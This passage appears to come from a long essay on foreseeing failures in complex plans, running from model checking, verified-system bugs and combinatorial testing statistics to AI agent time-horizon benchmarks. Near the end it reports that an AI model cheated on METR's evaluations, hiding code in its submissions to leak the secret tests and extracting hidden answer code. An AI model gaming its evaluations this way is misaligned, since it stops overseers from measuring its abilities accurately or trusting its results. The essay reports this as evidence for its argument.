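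The method fails when the diagrams become too large. For some calculations, such as multiplication, they grow exponentially whatever the order of the questions. In *Optimizing Symbolic Model Checking for Statecharts*, Chan, Anderson and colleagues ran into this limit with two aircraft systems. One was part of the requirements for TCAS II, which warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The other was a research model of the Boeing 777's electrical power system. The TCAS model had about 1.4 × 10^65 states and the power model about 10^27, but the power model was harder to check. An earlier study had completed many checks of the TCAS model, but no nontrivial check of the power model was feasible until Chan and colleagues improved the method.

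They traced the difference to the signals that tell each part of the system when to act. In TCAS, the signals come in the same order whatever the parts do. In the power model, a part sends a signal only when that part has changed, so the order depends on what has happened elsewhere, and the diagrams have to represent every possible order. Adding a counter that fixed the order made the checks much faster even though it increased the number of reachable states, so the number of states is a poor guide to how hard a system is to check.

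The search also found faults that simulation had missed. In one, a circuit breaker failed and then recovered, but stayed in its old position because it received no signal to move. As a result, one generator kept powering both main lines when each line should have had its own.

### Skipping orderings that make no difference

If a pharmacist labels a crate, a technician plugs in a printer, and neither step affects the other, both orderings end in the same state. The model checker can then follow just one, a technique called partial-order reduction. The three hospital teams with ten steps each have 5.6 trillion interleavings, which together pass through 1,331 different states. If no team's steps affected another team's, and the requirement concerned only the final state, the checker could follow a single interleaving through 31 states.

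It has to keep both orderings if one step can affect the other or if the requirement depends on which comes first. For example, it has to consider switching over the drug-ordering system both before and after the pharmacy moves.

The savings on realistic models are modest. Pelánek found that partial-order reduction works only on some models, where the search still needs 5 to 90 percent of the original memory. No single technique in that study cut memory much below 5 percent of the original. If each additional two-state component doubles the memory needed, a cut to 5 percent makes room for only about four more components. Pelánek recommends combining many simple techniques, and notes that claims of dramatic improvement often come from poor experiments.

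### Sound abstraction

Decision diagrams and partial-order reduction keep the model and search it more efficiently. An abstraction replaces the model with a smaller one, which might miss failures, but computer scientists can build the smaller model so that it includes every failure in the original.

One kind of abstraction divides the detailed states into groups, which can be chosen in any way. It allows a step from group G to group H whenever at least one state in G can lead to at least one state in H, and it counts a group as failed if any of its states is a failure. Every step in the detailed model then either stays inside a group or matches a step between groups, so every route to a failure has a matching route to a failed group. If a search of the groups finds no such route, the detailed model has no route to a failure either, even one that depends on a rare combination of conditions.

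This abstraction is sound, but it can produce false alarms. A route between groups may enter H at one state and leave it from another, even though no real sequence of events leads from the first to the second. Chan and colleagues mention a common shortcut that treats every comparison of numbers as a separate yes-or-no condition. The resulting model allows an aircraft to be above 1,000 metres but not above 500, so checking it may turn up a collision that could happen only to such an aircraft. To avoid this in TCAS, they represented the altitudes in full, which used 134 of the model's 227 variables.

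Putting every state into a single group is sound but not useful, because the checker then reports a possible failure for every plan that has a failure state, even an unreachable one. It is hard to find groups that are coarse enough to search but fine enough to avoid most false alarms. The groups only have to include everything that could happen, whereas the coarse-grained cellular automata had to predict what would happen.

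A computer can look for suitable groups automatically, in a loop called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement:

1. Group the states coarsely and search the groups for a route to a failure.
2. If there is no route, stop, because the detailed model meets the requirement.
3. If there is a route, try to follow it in the detailed model. If this works, stop and report a real failure.
4. If it doesn't work, split the group where the route breaks down and go back to step 1.

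Suppose the requirement is that insulin never goes into a warm refrigerator, and the coarse model records only whether the refrigerator is switched on and where the insulin is. The search finds a possible failure in which somebody switches on the refrigerator and puts the insulin in immediately. But in the detailed plan the refrigerator starts on Friday and the insulin moves on Sunday, so this is a false alarm. The computer splits "on" into "on for less than a day" and "on for at least a day", searches again and finds no route to the failure. This rules out the failure, as far as the model goes, without considering the lifts, the badges or the snow.

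The loop works badly when the requirement depends on many details, because the computer may keep splitting groups until there are as many groups as original states. The tight lift schedule for 200 patients may be such a case.

### Checking parts separately

A computer can sometimes check parts of a plan separately even when they affect one another, unlike the ten self-sufficient wards. Suppose the pharmacy can fill every order within half an hour if the wards send no more than 40 an hour. A computer can check the pharmacy under that assumption, then check separately that the wards never send more than 40.

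The result depends on the assumption being true, and it can also fail if the reasoning is circular. For example, the wards may send few orders only because they trust the pharmacy to be on time, while the pharmacy is on time only because the wards send few orders. Both checks could then pass, and one late delivery could still lead to many repeat orders. To avoid this, each side must rely only on what the other has already done.

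Programmers now apply these methods to large amounts of ordinary software. *Specula* (2026) describes an automated system that builds formal models from existing code and checks them, and reports 249 bugs in 48 systems, 200 of them found by model checking. The researchers had told the developers about 89 bugs, and the developers had confirmed 68, so many of the 249 still lacked outside confirmation.

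*Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes an effort to prove, one function at a time, that widely used code cannot misuse memory in certain ways. The effort found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities, which the researchers take as a sign that earlier testing had worked well. Writing down exactly what each function required did reveal missing safety warnings and documentation errors.

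### Shortcuts that hide failures

When a full search needs too much memory, people sometimes use methods that can miss failures. One method, bitstate hashing, stores a single bit for each state instead of the whole state. Two different states may share a bit, and the program then treats the second as already visited, skips it, and misses any failure reachable only through it. Pelánek notes that partial searches like this can find errors but can't prove that a system is correct.

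People also simplify models by hand, without making sure that the result is sound. Merz, in *Model Checking*, gives the example of a protocol that lets two people, Alice and Bob, confirm each other's identity over an insecure network. Each makes up a secret number, and they exchange the numbers in three encrypted messages. The protocol had been public for about 17 years before anyone found a serious flaw in it, with the help of model checking.

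To keep his model small, Merz allowed only three participants, gave Alice and Bob one conversation each, and let the intruder remember only one message. The model checker still found the attack in a fraction of a second. Alice starts a conversation with the intruder, who uses her secret number to impersonate her to Bob. Bob encrypts his reply for Alice, so the intruder can't read it and forwards it to her. She decrypts Bob's number and sends it to the intruder, who can now convince Bob that he is talking to Alice.

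Adding Bob's name to his reply prevents this attack, and the corrected model passed every check. But Merz warns that passing these checks doesn't prove the protocol correct, because errors that arise when several conversations overlap can't be found with this model. Although the simplifications were unsound, checking the model exposed a flaw that people had overlooked for years.

### Bugs in verified systems

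A sound method guarantees only that the model meets the requirement. The system can still fail if the model leaves out something that matters or if the requirement isn't what people wanted. To find out how often this happens, researchers have looked for bugs in systems with computer-checked proofs of correctness. Such proofs go beyond model checking, but they also depend on a model and a requirement.

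Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers. The rules by which the servers coordinate, known as the protocol, are notoriously hard to get right. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months reading the code and testing it, and found 16 bugs:

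| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Written requirement | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tools used for the verification | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about the verified part's surroundings. Verdi's connecting code assumed that a user's request would always arrive in one piece, and crashed when only part of it came. It also deleted the old backup of its data before the new one was safely on disk. In another case, the proof covered what a function calculated but not how much memory it used, so a server could crash when another had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

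IronFleet's written requirement didn't state that the system must carry out each request only once. The program did so anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch this off, the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug. The most worrying error was in a tool that ran the verification. If the proof checker crashed, the tool could report that even a plainly wrong program had passed.

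Over one year, users and developers of four unverified systems reported 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues caution against comparing the numbers directly, because the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users. But finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems after a long, deliberate search is good evidence that the proofs worked for the part they covered. A bug could survive there only if a mistake in the program coincided with a matching mistake in the requirement or the tools.

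Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, allow a fairer comparison. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random programs, translated each one with several compilers and compared the results. A compiler whose result differed from the majority was probably wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers.

One of the compilers tested was CompCert, most of which came with a computer-checked proof. Six similar bugs were in an unverified part that reads the source program, and one of them made a compiled program conclude that −1 is greater than 0. Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, caught the oversized numbers.

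Compilers have a middle stage that rewrites programs to make them faster. The researchers found bugs in this stage in every compiler they tested except CompCert. After about six years of computing time, they had found no program that CompCert's newest version translated wrongly. The test programs had no decimal numbers, text or functions that call themselves, so the tests provide little evidence about how CompCert handles those features.

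More recent but disputed evidence comes from cryptography. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two partly verified libraries from the company Cryspen, also called CE Labs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that stopped the messaging app Signal from decrypting some messages. Cryspen replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that bugs have repeatedly appeared in unverified components, while large verified ones have remained free of them.

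Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, rejected this in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026). Its later post, *The Verification Facade* (2026), attributes 16 vulnerabilities to unverified code, wrong requirements, false proofs and false assumptions in the proofs. Kobeissi adds in that post that Cryspen's tools verify a translation of the program, which can differ from the original in ways that affect security. Both companies have a stake in the dispute, but even by Kobeissi's count, most of the original 13 bugs were outside the verified code.

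Written requirements are often wrong too. *Vero* (2026), a test of whether AI can build verified software, checked the requirements for its own 43 projects and found 38 defects in nine of them. Some requirements contradicted the program they described, and some were impossible for any program to meet. Several left out a condition on the inputs. This kind of check can't detect a requirement that has the same mistake as the program.

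### From chips to plans

A chip designer can write a complete rule for how one state follows another, because the factory makes the chip to follow that rule and tests whether it does. A hospital's written procedures don't completely describe what its nurses will do.

The requirement is also harder to write. Suppose the hospital requires that every patient on Friday's list reach the right room by Sunday night. A plan can meet this requirement and still leave behind a woman who came in through the emergency department on Saturday. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) makes a similar point about software security. If programmers wrongly trust part of the system and write that trust into the requirement, a computer will prove that the system meets the flawed requirement. They may also weaken a requirement under deadline pressure until the proof succeeds.

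Model checking can correct a requirement as well as a design. Chan and colleagues first thought that both backup power lines on the Boeing should survive any two failures. The model checker produced a counterexample in which only one did. They went back to the documents and found that one was enough.

Early AI researchers found it difficult to write a complete model when they tried to describe ordinary actions in logic. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, called this the qualification problem. His *Circumscription* (1980) gives the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. There are always more conditions to add, and a complete list would be impractically long. Lift 3 likewise needs power, a working door, a load below its limit and a doorway clear of trolleys, and an inspector must not have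 locked it for the weekend.

McCarthy's solution was to let a program assume that the only obstacles are those it has reason to expect, conclude that the plan will work, and withdraw that conclusion if it learns of another obstacle. People do much the same. This allows a planner to act, but the conclusion can be false, so the method doesn't give the guarantee that a sound abstraction does.

### Drawing a better boundary

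One reply is that a good modeller doesn't have to list the obstacles. A sound abstraction groups them under one condition, "lift 3 isn't running", which covers the trolley, the inspector and every cause that nobody has thought of. If the model allows the lift to stop at any moment, a plan that passes the check will still work, whatever causes the stoppage.

The drawback is again false alarms. If all 200 components can go off plan at once, hardly any plan will pass, so the planner has to limit how many can do so together. The Boeing model had 17 possible failures of power sources and circuit breakers, and one requirement was that the main lines keep their power as long as no more than one failure is present. A limit of two at a time leaves 154 combinations to consider out of 131,072. But no model checker can establish that real failures will stay within the limit. That depends on how many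 things go wrong together in real accidents.

Grouping causes also works only for effects that can be represented in the model. A model in which the lift either runs or stops leaves out the case where the lift runs normally but jolts a patient's breathing tube loose. The planner has to think of the tube to add that failure to the model.

Better modellers think of more, and the software studies suggest that this helps. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three systems and no bugs in its connecting code. CompCert's main developer extended the verified part after learning of the bugs in the reader. Fonseca and colleagues found that the faulty parts usually amounted to only a few hundred lines, and their own testing tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. All these bugs could have been found from existing code and documents, so a superintelligence that had studied them closely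 would probably have caught most or all of them. These human oversights are therefore only weak evidence of a limit that applies to every planner.

A plan that involves people depends on facts that nobody has written down, such as which pharmacist will be too tired on Sunday to notice a wrong label. A better modeller may recognise that tiredness matters and add a second check of the labels. But the planner still has to find out from the hospital whether the second pharmacist will read the labels or just sign the form.

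A planner can also test the model for gaps. Fonseca and colleagues suggest breaking a program on purpose and checking whether it still passes verification. Their tool disables random pieces of code, and found changes that exposed the gap in IronFleet's requirement after an average of 18 to about 8,000 attempts, depending on the function. A hospital could delete the step in which a technician checks the refrigerator's temperature. If the model checker still reports that the insulin is safe, the model probably leaves out whatever made the check necessary. But this only tests steps already in the plan, so it wouldn't reveal that the plan lacks a step to keep the birthing-room doors closed.

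## How many parts take part in real failures

How well a planner can foresee failures by checking small combinations of conditions depends on how many conditions real failures usually require. The best evidence comes from software, because programmers record failures and can often reproduce them.

### Conditions that trigger software failures

In 1999, researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, began counting how many conditions it takes to trigger a failure. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives the example of a medical device that failed when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. The failure needed both conditions, so it is an interaction of order 2.

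Wallace and Kuhn (2001), in *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, analysed 15 years of recalls. Kuhn and Reilly (2002), in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, read bug reports from the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, added error reports from a NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data. The percentages below are cumulative:

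| System | Reports | One condition | At most two | At most three | Highest number found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 | 65% | 97% | 97–99% | 4 |
| Web browser | 194 | 29% | 76% | 95% | 6 |
| Web server | 171 | 42% | 70% | 89% | 6 |
| NASA data system | 329 | 67% | 93% | 98% | 6 or fewer |

(The 65 percent comes from a tutorial by SBA Research (2019), an Austrian security research centre.)

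Other studies found a similar maximum. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* lists six studies in which the largest number of factors that combined to cause a failure was between four and six, but it calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive". In one of those studies, researchers had planted the faults themselves. NIST's *Our Research Program* now puts the maximum at six factors across thousands of failure reports.

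According to Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009), testing only pairs of inputs would have found between 50 and 97 percent of faults, depending on the study. One of the worse results came from a program that planned and carried out spacecraft operations for NASA. Testing all pairs found more than 80 percent of certain bugs in its planning software, but only about half of those in the parts that executed the plans and connected them to the spacecraft.

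Big disasters don't necessarily need more conditions than small ones. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the Ariane 5 rocket was lost because it flew faster horizontally than its predecessor, which made a conversion between number formats fail. On the warship USS Yorktown, a single zero in a database caused a division by zero that crashed the network and disabled the ship. But a more complex series of events caused the Mars Pathfinder failure.

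### Events and machines in large systems

Browsers and medical devices are fairly self-contained. A hospital move is more like a system in which many machines work at once and any of them may stop. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied 198 serious failures that users reported in five widely used systems of this kind. They chose the failures at random from those that met their criteria and reproduced 73.

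These systems often run on hundreds or thousands of machines, but 84 percent of the failures needed at most two machines, and 98 percent needed at most three. Seventy-three percent of the failures needed at most two events, such as starting a service or losing contact with a machine, and 90 percent needed at most three. About 5 percent needed more than four events, though with a sample of 198 failures, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 9 percent.

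These failures are harder to find than the number of events suggests. An event often has to happen to a particular block of data, and the order mattered in 88 percent of the failures with several events, or about two-thirds of all failures. In one case, a user uploaded a file and added to it, and then a second machine started. The system had recorded the old version number of the data, so it kept failing to make a second copy to protect the file. A computer can still go through every ordered triple among 200 steps, although there are 7,880,400 of them, six times as many as unordered triples.

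Yuan and colleagues also looked at the 48 failures that cut off most users or lost most of their data. In 92 percent of these, the software had detected a smaller error but handled it wrongly. One cluster of 4,000 machines went down because a programmer had left only an error message and a "TODO" note where the code to handle an error should have been. In another system, a computer with faulty memory reported nearly every block of data it read as corrupt. The central machine accepted the reports and marked good data as lost for everyone.

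This is a problem for planners who rely on correcting failures, because the correcting steps can turn a small problem into a disaster. Simple tests of those steps would have exposed the fault in 58 percent of the 48 cases.

### Covering every small combination

A planner can check many small combinations in one test. Suppose three switches can each be on or off. The switches form three pairs with four combinations each, which makes twelve cases. Four tests cover them all: one with every switch off, and one for each way of having exactly two switches on. A set of tests is called a covering array if, for any t components, every combination of their conditions appears in at least one test. In this example, t is 2.

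If each of 200 components can be either on plan or off plan, 11 tests cover every combination of conditions for every pair. In the first test, all components are on plan, which covers the case where both members of a pair are. For the other ten, the planner gives each component a different set of six tests in which it is off plan. Two sets of six drawn from ten tests must overlap, so both components are off plan together at least once. Because the sets are the same size but not identical, each component is also off plan at least once while the other is on plan.

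There are 10!/(6!4!) = 210 ways to choose six tests out of ten, so the method works for up to 210 components. In 1973, Katona and, independently, Kleitman and Spencer proved that no method can cover more components with the same number of tests. The maximum for N tests is (N−1)!/(k!(N−1−k)!), where k is N/2 rounded up. Ten tests can cover only 126 components, so 200 components need 11 tests.

For larger groups, random tests give an upper limit on the number needed. If a coin toss decides the condition of each component, a test has a 1 in 2^t chance of including any particular case. N tests all miss that case with probability (1 − 2^−t)^N. When this probability times the number of cases is below 1, at least one set of N tests must cover every case. For 200 components, this gives:

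| Group size (t) | Cases to cover | Tests that are certainly enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,600 | 40 (the best set has 11) |
| 3 | about 10.5 million | 122 |
| 4 | about 1 billion | 322 |
| 5 | about 81 billion | 792 |
| 6 | about 5.3 trillion | 1,861 |

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives the general rule that the number of tests needed to cover all groups of t components grows in proportion to v^t log n, for n components with v conditions each. A bigger plan therefore needs few extra tests. With 400 components, 12 tests cover all pairs, and the limit for groups of six rises only from 1,861 to 2,127. Larger groups need far more tests. If a computer simulates one weekend a second, 1,861 tests take about half an hour, but covering groups of fifty takes at least 2^50 tests, or about 36 million years.

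The hospital would have trouble using these tests as they stand. In ten of the 11 tests for pairs, about 120 of the 200 components are off plan. If a broken lift alone would stop the move, every test that includes one fails for that reason, and the planner learns nothing about what else would have gone wrong. Covering arrays work better when every condition is an acceptable setting, such as which of two routes a patient takes.

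For breakdowns, the planner can instead simulate each small set of failures separately, with everything else going as planned. If simulating a weekend takes one second, all the pairs would take about five and a half hours and all the triples 15 days. The sets of six would take about 2,600 years on one computer, or a day on a million computers, so foreseeing failures of order 6 this way is possible but takes a lot of computing.

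Delays and temperatures also have more than two possible values. The planner can group these values, for example by treating all delays under ten minutes as the same, but will miss a failure that happens only after a delay of exactly four minutes. For this reason, Kuhn and colleagues call such testing "pseudoexhaustive". They also warn that it may work less well for software that depends on the order of events. Most of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied depended on that order.

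### A bug 35 steps deep

*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015), a paper by Amazon engineers, describes a failure that seems far more complicated than any of these. It involves DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. One engineer had tested it on a simulated network that lost, repeated and reordered messages, run it for long periods under heavy load, and written informal proofs that the design was correct. He then wrote a formal model and used a model checker to search it on ten machines. The search found a bug that could lose data, and the shortest sequence of events leading to it had 35 steps.

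The database bug took 35 steps, but any number of them could have been unusual, so it wasn't necessarily an interaction of order 35. Similarly, the hospital might have to complete thirty ordinary steps before anyone could put insulin into a warm refrigerator, and only the last few would involve anything unusual. A planner who tried only short sequences would still have missed the database bug.

Newcombe and colleagues write that such combinations can't be dismissed as improbable, because Amazon's engineers have seen many that were at least as complicated. Amazon's size helps explain why. Its storage service was handling 1.1 million requests a second by 2013, so an event that occurs once in a trillion requests would happen every ten or eleven days. The hospital moves only once, so it can ignore many combinations that Amazon can't, unless something makes them much more likely on that weekend.

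The bug therefore suggests that people and ordinary tests can't be relied on to find every failure. It is weaker evidence that failures can't be foreseen, because a machine found the bug by searching a model that one engineer had written in a couple of weeks.

### The outage of October 2025

In October 2025, another fault in DynamoDB's supporting software set off an outage that disrupted many other Amazon services. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the fault was in the programs that update the database's entries in the internet's address directory. One program regularly writes a new plan for these entries. Three copies of a second program, called the Enactor, independently apply the plans, so that if one copy fails, the others can continue.

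One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, the first program wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them and began deleting old plans. Just then, the delayed Enactor overwrote the main entry with its old plan, relying on a check that was now out of date. The second Enactor deleted that plan as obsolete, which left the entry empty. The inconsistency also blocked further automatic updates, so people had to repair it.

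By a rough count, the outage took four conditions: a long delay, several newer plans, a clean-up by another Enactor, and an old plan applied at just the wrong moment. That is within the range NIST found. The outage shows that a combination of only a few conditions can go unnoticed in an important system run by experienced engineers, though it is not evidence that serious failures need dozens of conditions.

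The events that followed are harder to fit into NIST's count. Engineers restored the directory in under three hours, but the disruption lasted more than fourteen. Amazon's servers hold temporary leases that let a management program assign new work to them, and many leases had expired while the directory was down. So many servers needed new leases at once that requests timed out before the program could finish them, and the timed-out requests went back into the queue. AWS says it had no established procedure for recovering from this.

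A hospital pharmacy could get stuck in the same way. Suppose a pharmacist fills one order a minute, and doctors cancel and resend any order that takes more than 30 minutes. If the backlog grows beyond 30 orders and new ones keep arriving, the pharmacist may spend the rest of the day filling orders already cancelled.

If each order is a component, this failure needs more than thirty components in a particular state, so checking every group of six would never reveal it. But if the planner's model records the length of the queue, the failure needs only one condition, that more than thirty orders are waiting. Similarly, one of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied needed more than 1,024 machines, because the system hung when the number of connections exceeded a limit. The number of conditions a failure needs therefore depends partly on how the planner describes the system, and a good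 abstraction can reduce it from very many to a few.

Someone still has to think of the queue. A decade earlier, Newcombe and colleagues had written about slowdowns that sustain themselves because programs repeat their requests. They knew of no feasible way to model a real system so that a computer could predict these slowdowns.

### Failures missing from the records

NIST's table includes only failures that somebody noticed, reported and understood well enough to count the conditions. Kuhn and Reilly acknowledge that people may simply have found the easier bugs, which could make the counts too low. They also mention that the counts for the web server may be too high, because reports on it often listed many settings, some of which may have had nothing to do with the failure.

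The gap is largest for medical devices. Only 109 of 342 recalls contained enough information to count the conditions, and 106 of those failures needed at most two. If the other 233 all needed three or more, the true share needing at most two would be 31 percent rather than 97. Wallace and Kuhn also studied only failures that had caused no death or injury.

The table covers 803 reports, and researchers classified none of them as needing more than six conditions. If the reports were a random sample, we could be 95 percent confident that at most about 0.4 percent of failures need seven or more. If the true figure is 10 percent, simple failures must be about thirty times as likely as complex ones to appear in such records. A bias that large is possible, particularly for failures that nobody can reproduce. The 0.4 percent limit is also slightly too low, because Kuhn and Reilly couldn't classify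 every bug.

Some failures are missing from the records because their conditions almost never occur together, so they are unlikely to trouble the hospital. If each component has an independent 1 percent chance of going off plan, as assumed earlier, failures that need seven or more breakdowns can ruin at most about 0.4 percent of weekends, however many such failures there are. Failures that happen fairly often but are missing because nobody can explain them are more worrying, and we can't learn from the records how common they are.

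Exhaustive testing avoids this bias, because it finds complex failures as easily as simple ones. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that in several studies, tests of all groups of four to six conditions found every fault that exhaustive testing found. These comparisons are the best evidence that the low numbers are real, but researchers can make them only with programs small enough to test exhaustively.

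### One weekend, with people in it

Programmers can run thousands of tests, fix what they find and run them again. If the hospital rehearsed its whole move every weekend, 1,861 tests would take about 36 years, so it has to run nearly all of them in a simulation. The simulation may leave out the causes of some failures. We can learn little about such gaps from the software studies, because their tests ran the actual program.

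People also respond to what they see, often in the same way. If the hospital's switchboard stops answering, hundreds of relatives may call again or drive to the building. Their reaction has a single cause, so although it would seem almost impossible to a planner who assumes that each relative acts independently, a planner who expects it can treat it as one condition. How well this works depends on how accurately the planner can predict crowds, which counts of software conditions don't measure.

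NIST's ceiling of six is least reassuring when somebody wants the plan to fail. An opponent can bring about seven conditions on purpose, even if they would never occur together by chance. Many attacks need fewer. The one on Alice and Bob's protocol needed only a dishonest participant and two overlapping conversations. But if the planner has removed every failure of order 6 or less, a determined opponent will look for one of order 7, or for something that isn't on the planner's list.

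## What AI systems have shown so far

A planner can avoid disaster by foreseeing failures, by carrying out every step without error, or by correcting failures as they happen. Researchers have tested AI systems on tasks that need one or more of these abilities. But nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing an AI's prediction of how a large real plan would fail with what then happened. None of the tested systems is a superintelligence, so their mistakes are weak evidence about what every planner must miss.

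### Long software tasks

The best-known measurements of how well AI agents complete long tasks come from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. Agents are language models that can use tools, such as a command line, over many steps. METR gives an agent more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of them too. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success on a task from how long the task takes a person.

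METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is predicted to succeed 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a person, and the agent is usually several times faster.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon |
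|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at most 0.19 |

The first three rows come from METR's original set of tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed the figures for o3 and GPT-5. Mythos was tested on a larger set that METR introduced in January 2026. When METR (2026) re-estimated Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on the larger set, it rose by only 11 percent, so the change of tasks probably explains little of the jump to 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its tasks are that long.

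The ratio in the last column depends on how the risk of failure is spread over a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of human work. If so, the 50% horizon is a half-life, and the agent's success rate halves each time the task gets longer by that amount. Since 0.5^0.32 is about 0.8, the 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

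All four ratios are lower than that. Opus 4.5 is the extreme case. Its 50% horizon was twice as long as GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer.

A low ratio could mean that the risk falls as a task goes on, or that some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. If an agent had a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, its 50% horizon would be about three hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes. The ratio would be 0.22, the same as o3's, even though the risk stays constant within each task. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that difficulty varies a lot. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

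In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard rate in February 2026, after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found a falling risk for every model. He said Opus 4.5 puzzled him. He also noted that two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. A hospital would care much more about the 99% horizon than the 50% one.

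Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such curves can't establish that the risk falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. If the risk is constant, the chance that two separate runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a comparable two-hour task succeeds. If the risk falls as the agent works, the second hour of the long task is safer than the first, so the pair's success rate matches that of a single task longer than two hours. If the risk rises, it matches that of a task shorter than two hours.

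For the five most capable models on METR's original tasks, the median match was about 1 hour 19 minutes, which suggests a rising risk. One possible reason is that steps interfere with one another. The number of pairs of steps grows roughly as the square of the number of steps, so if every pair had the same small chance of a harmful interaction, the match would be √2 hours, or about 1 hour 25 minutes.

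But the data would look the same if tasks that take people twice as long were more than twice as hard for an AI. Zhao's calculation also assumes that difficulty varies equally at every length and that runs are independent, and the data can't confirm either assumption. On METR's newer tasks, the evidence of a rising risk disappears when Zhao keeps only the tasks that people were timed on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports a risk that rises with the number of steps, but its figures are hard to interpret. It gives an average reliability of 61 percent per step and a 42 percent chance of completing eight steps, although eight independent steps at 61 percent each would all succeed only about 2 percent of the time (0.61^8).

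These tests mostly measure how well an agent carries out a task and corrects its mistakes. METR describes a typical task of several hours as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. An agent that foresaw all of them would get the same score as one that fixed them one after another. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes. This supports the view that planners correct failures instead of foreseeing them, at least when they can run a program, see it fail and try again.

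### Messier work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude, so a 16-hour horizon in programming doesn't imply a 16-hour horizon in planning a hospital move.

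Ramez Naam argued in 2014 that AI would progress more slowly than many people feared. He makes a similar point in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. He argues that horizons on real research are far shorter than METR's chart suggests, and that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on the chart predicted.

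*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is an update METR published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, AI models had to design new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a test is closer to planning than most programming is, because the designer has to anticipate how someone could pass it without having the ability it is meant to measure.

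AI models are better at finding such weaknesses in tests people have designed. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR concluded that its measurement of the model's horizon depended heavily on how it treated these attempts.

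This is modest evidence for the second position, that a clever planner can find failures others miss. METR's staff are experts who look for such loopholes, and the model still found some they had left open. But the model, like an attacker, needed only one weakness. It could also try things and see what happened, so its success doesn't show that it could have listed the loopholes in advance.

### A million moves without an error

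In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty.

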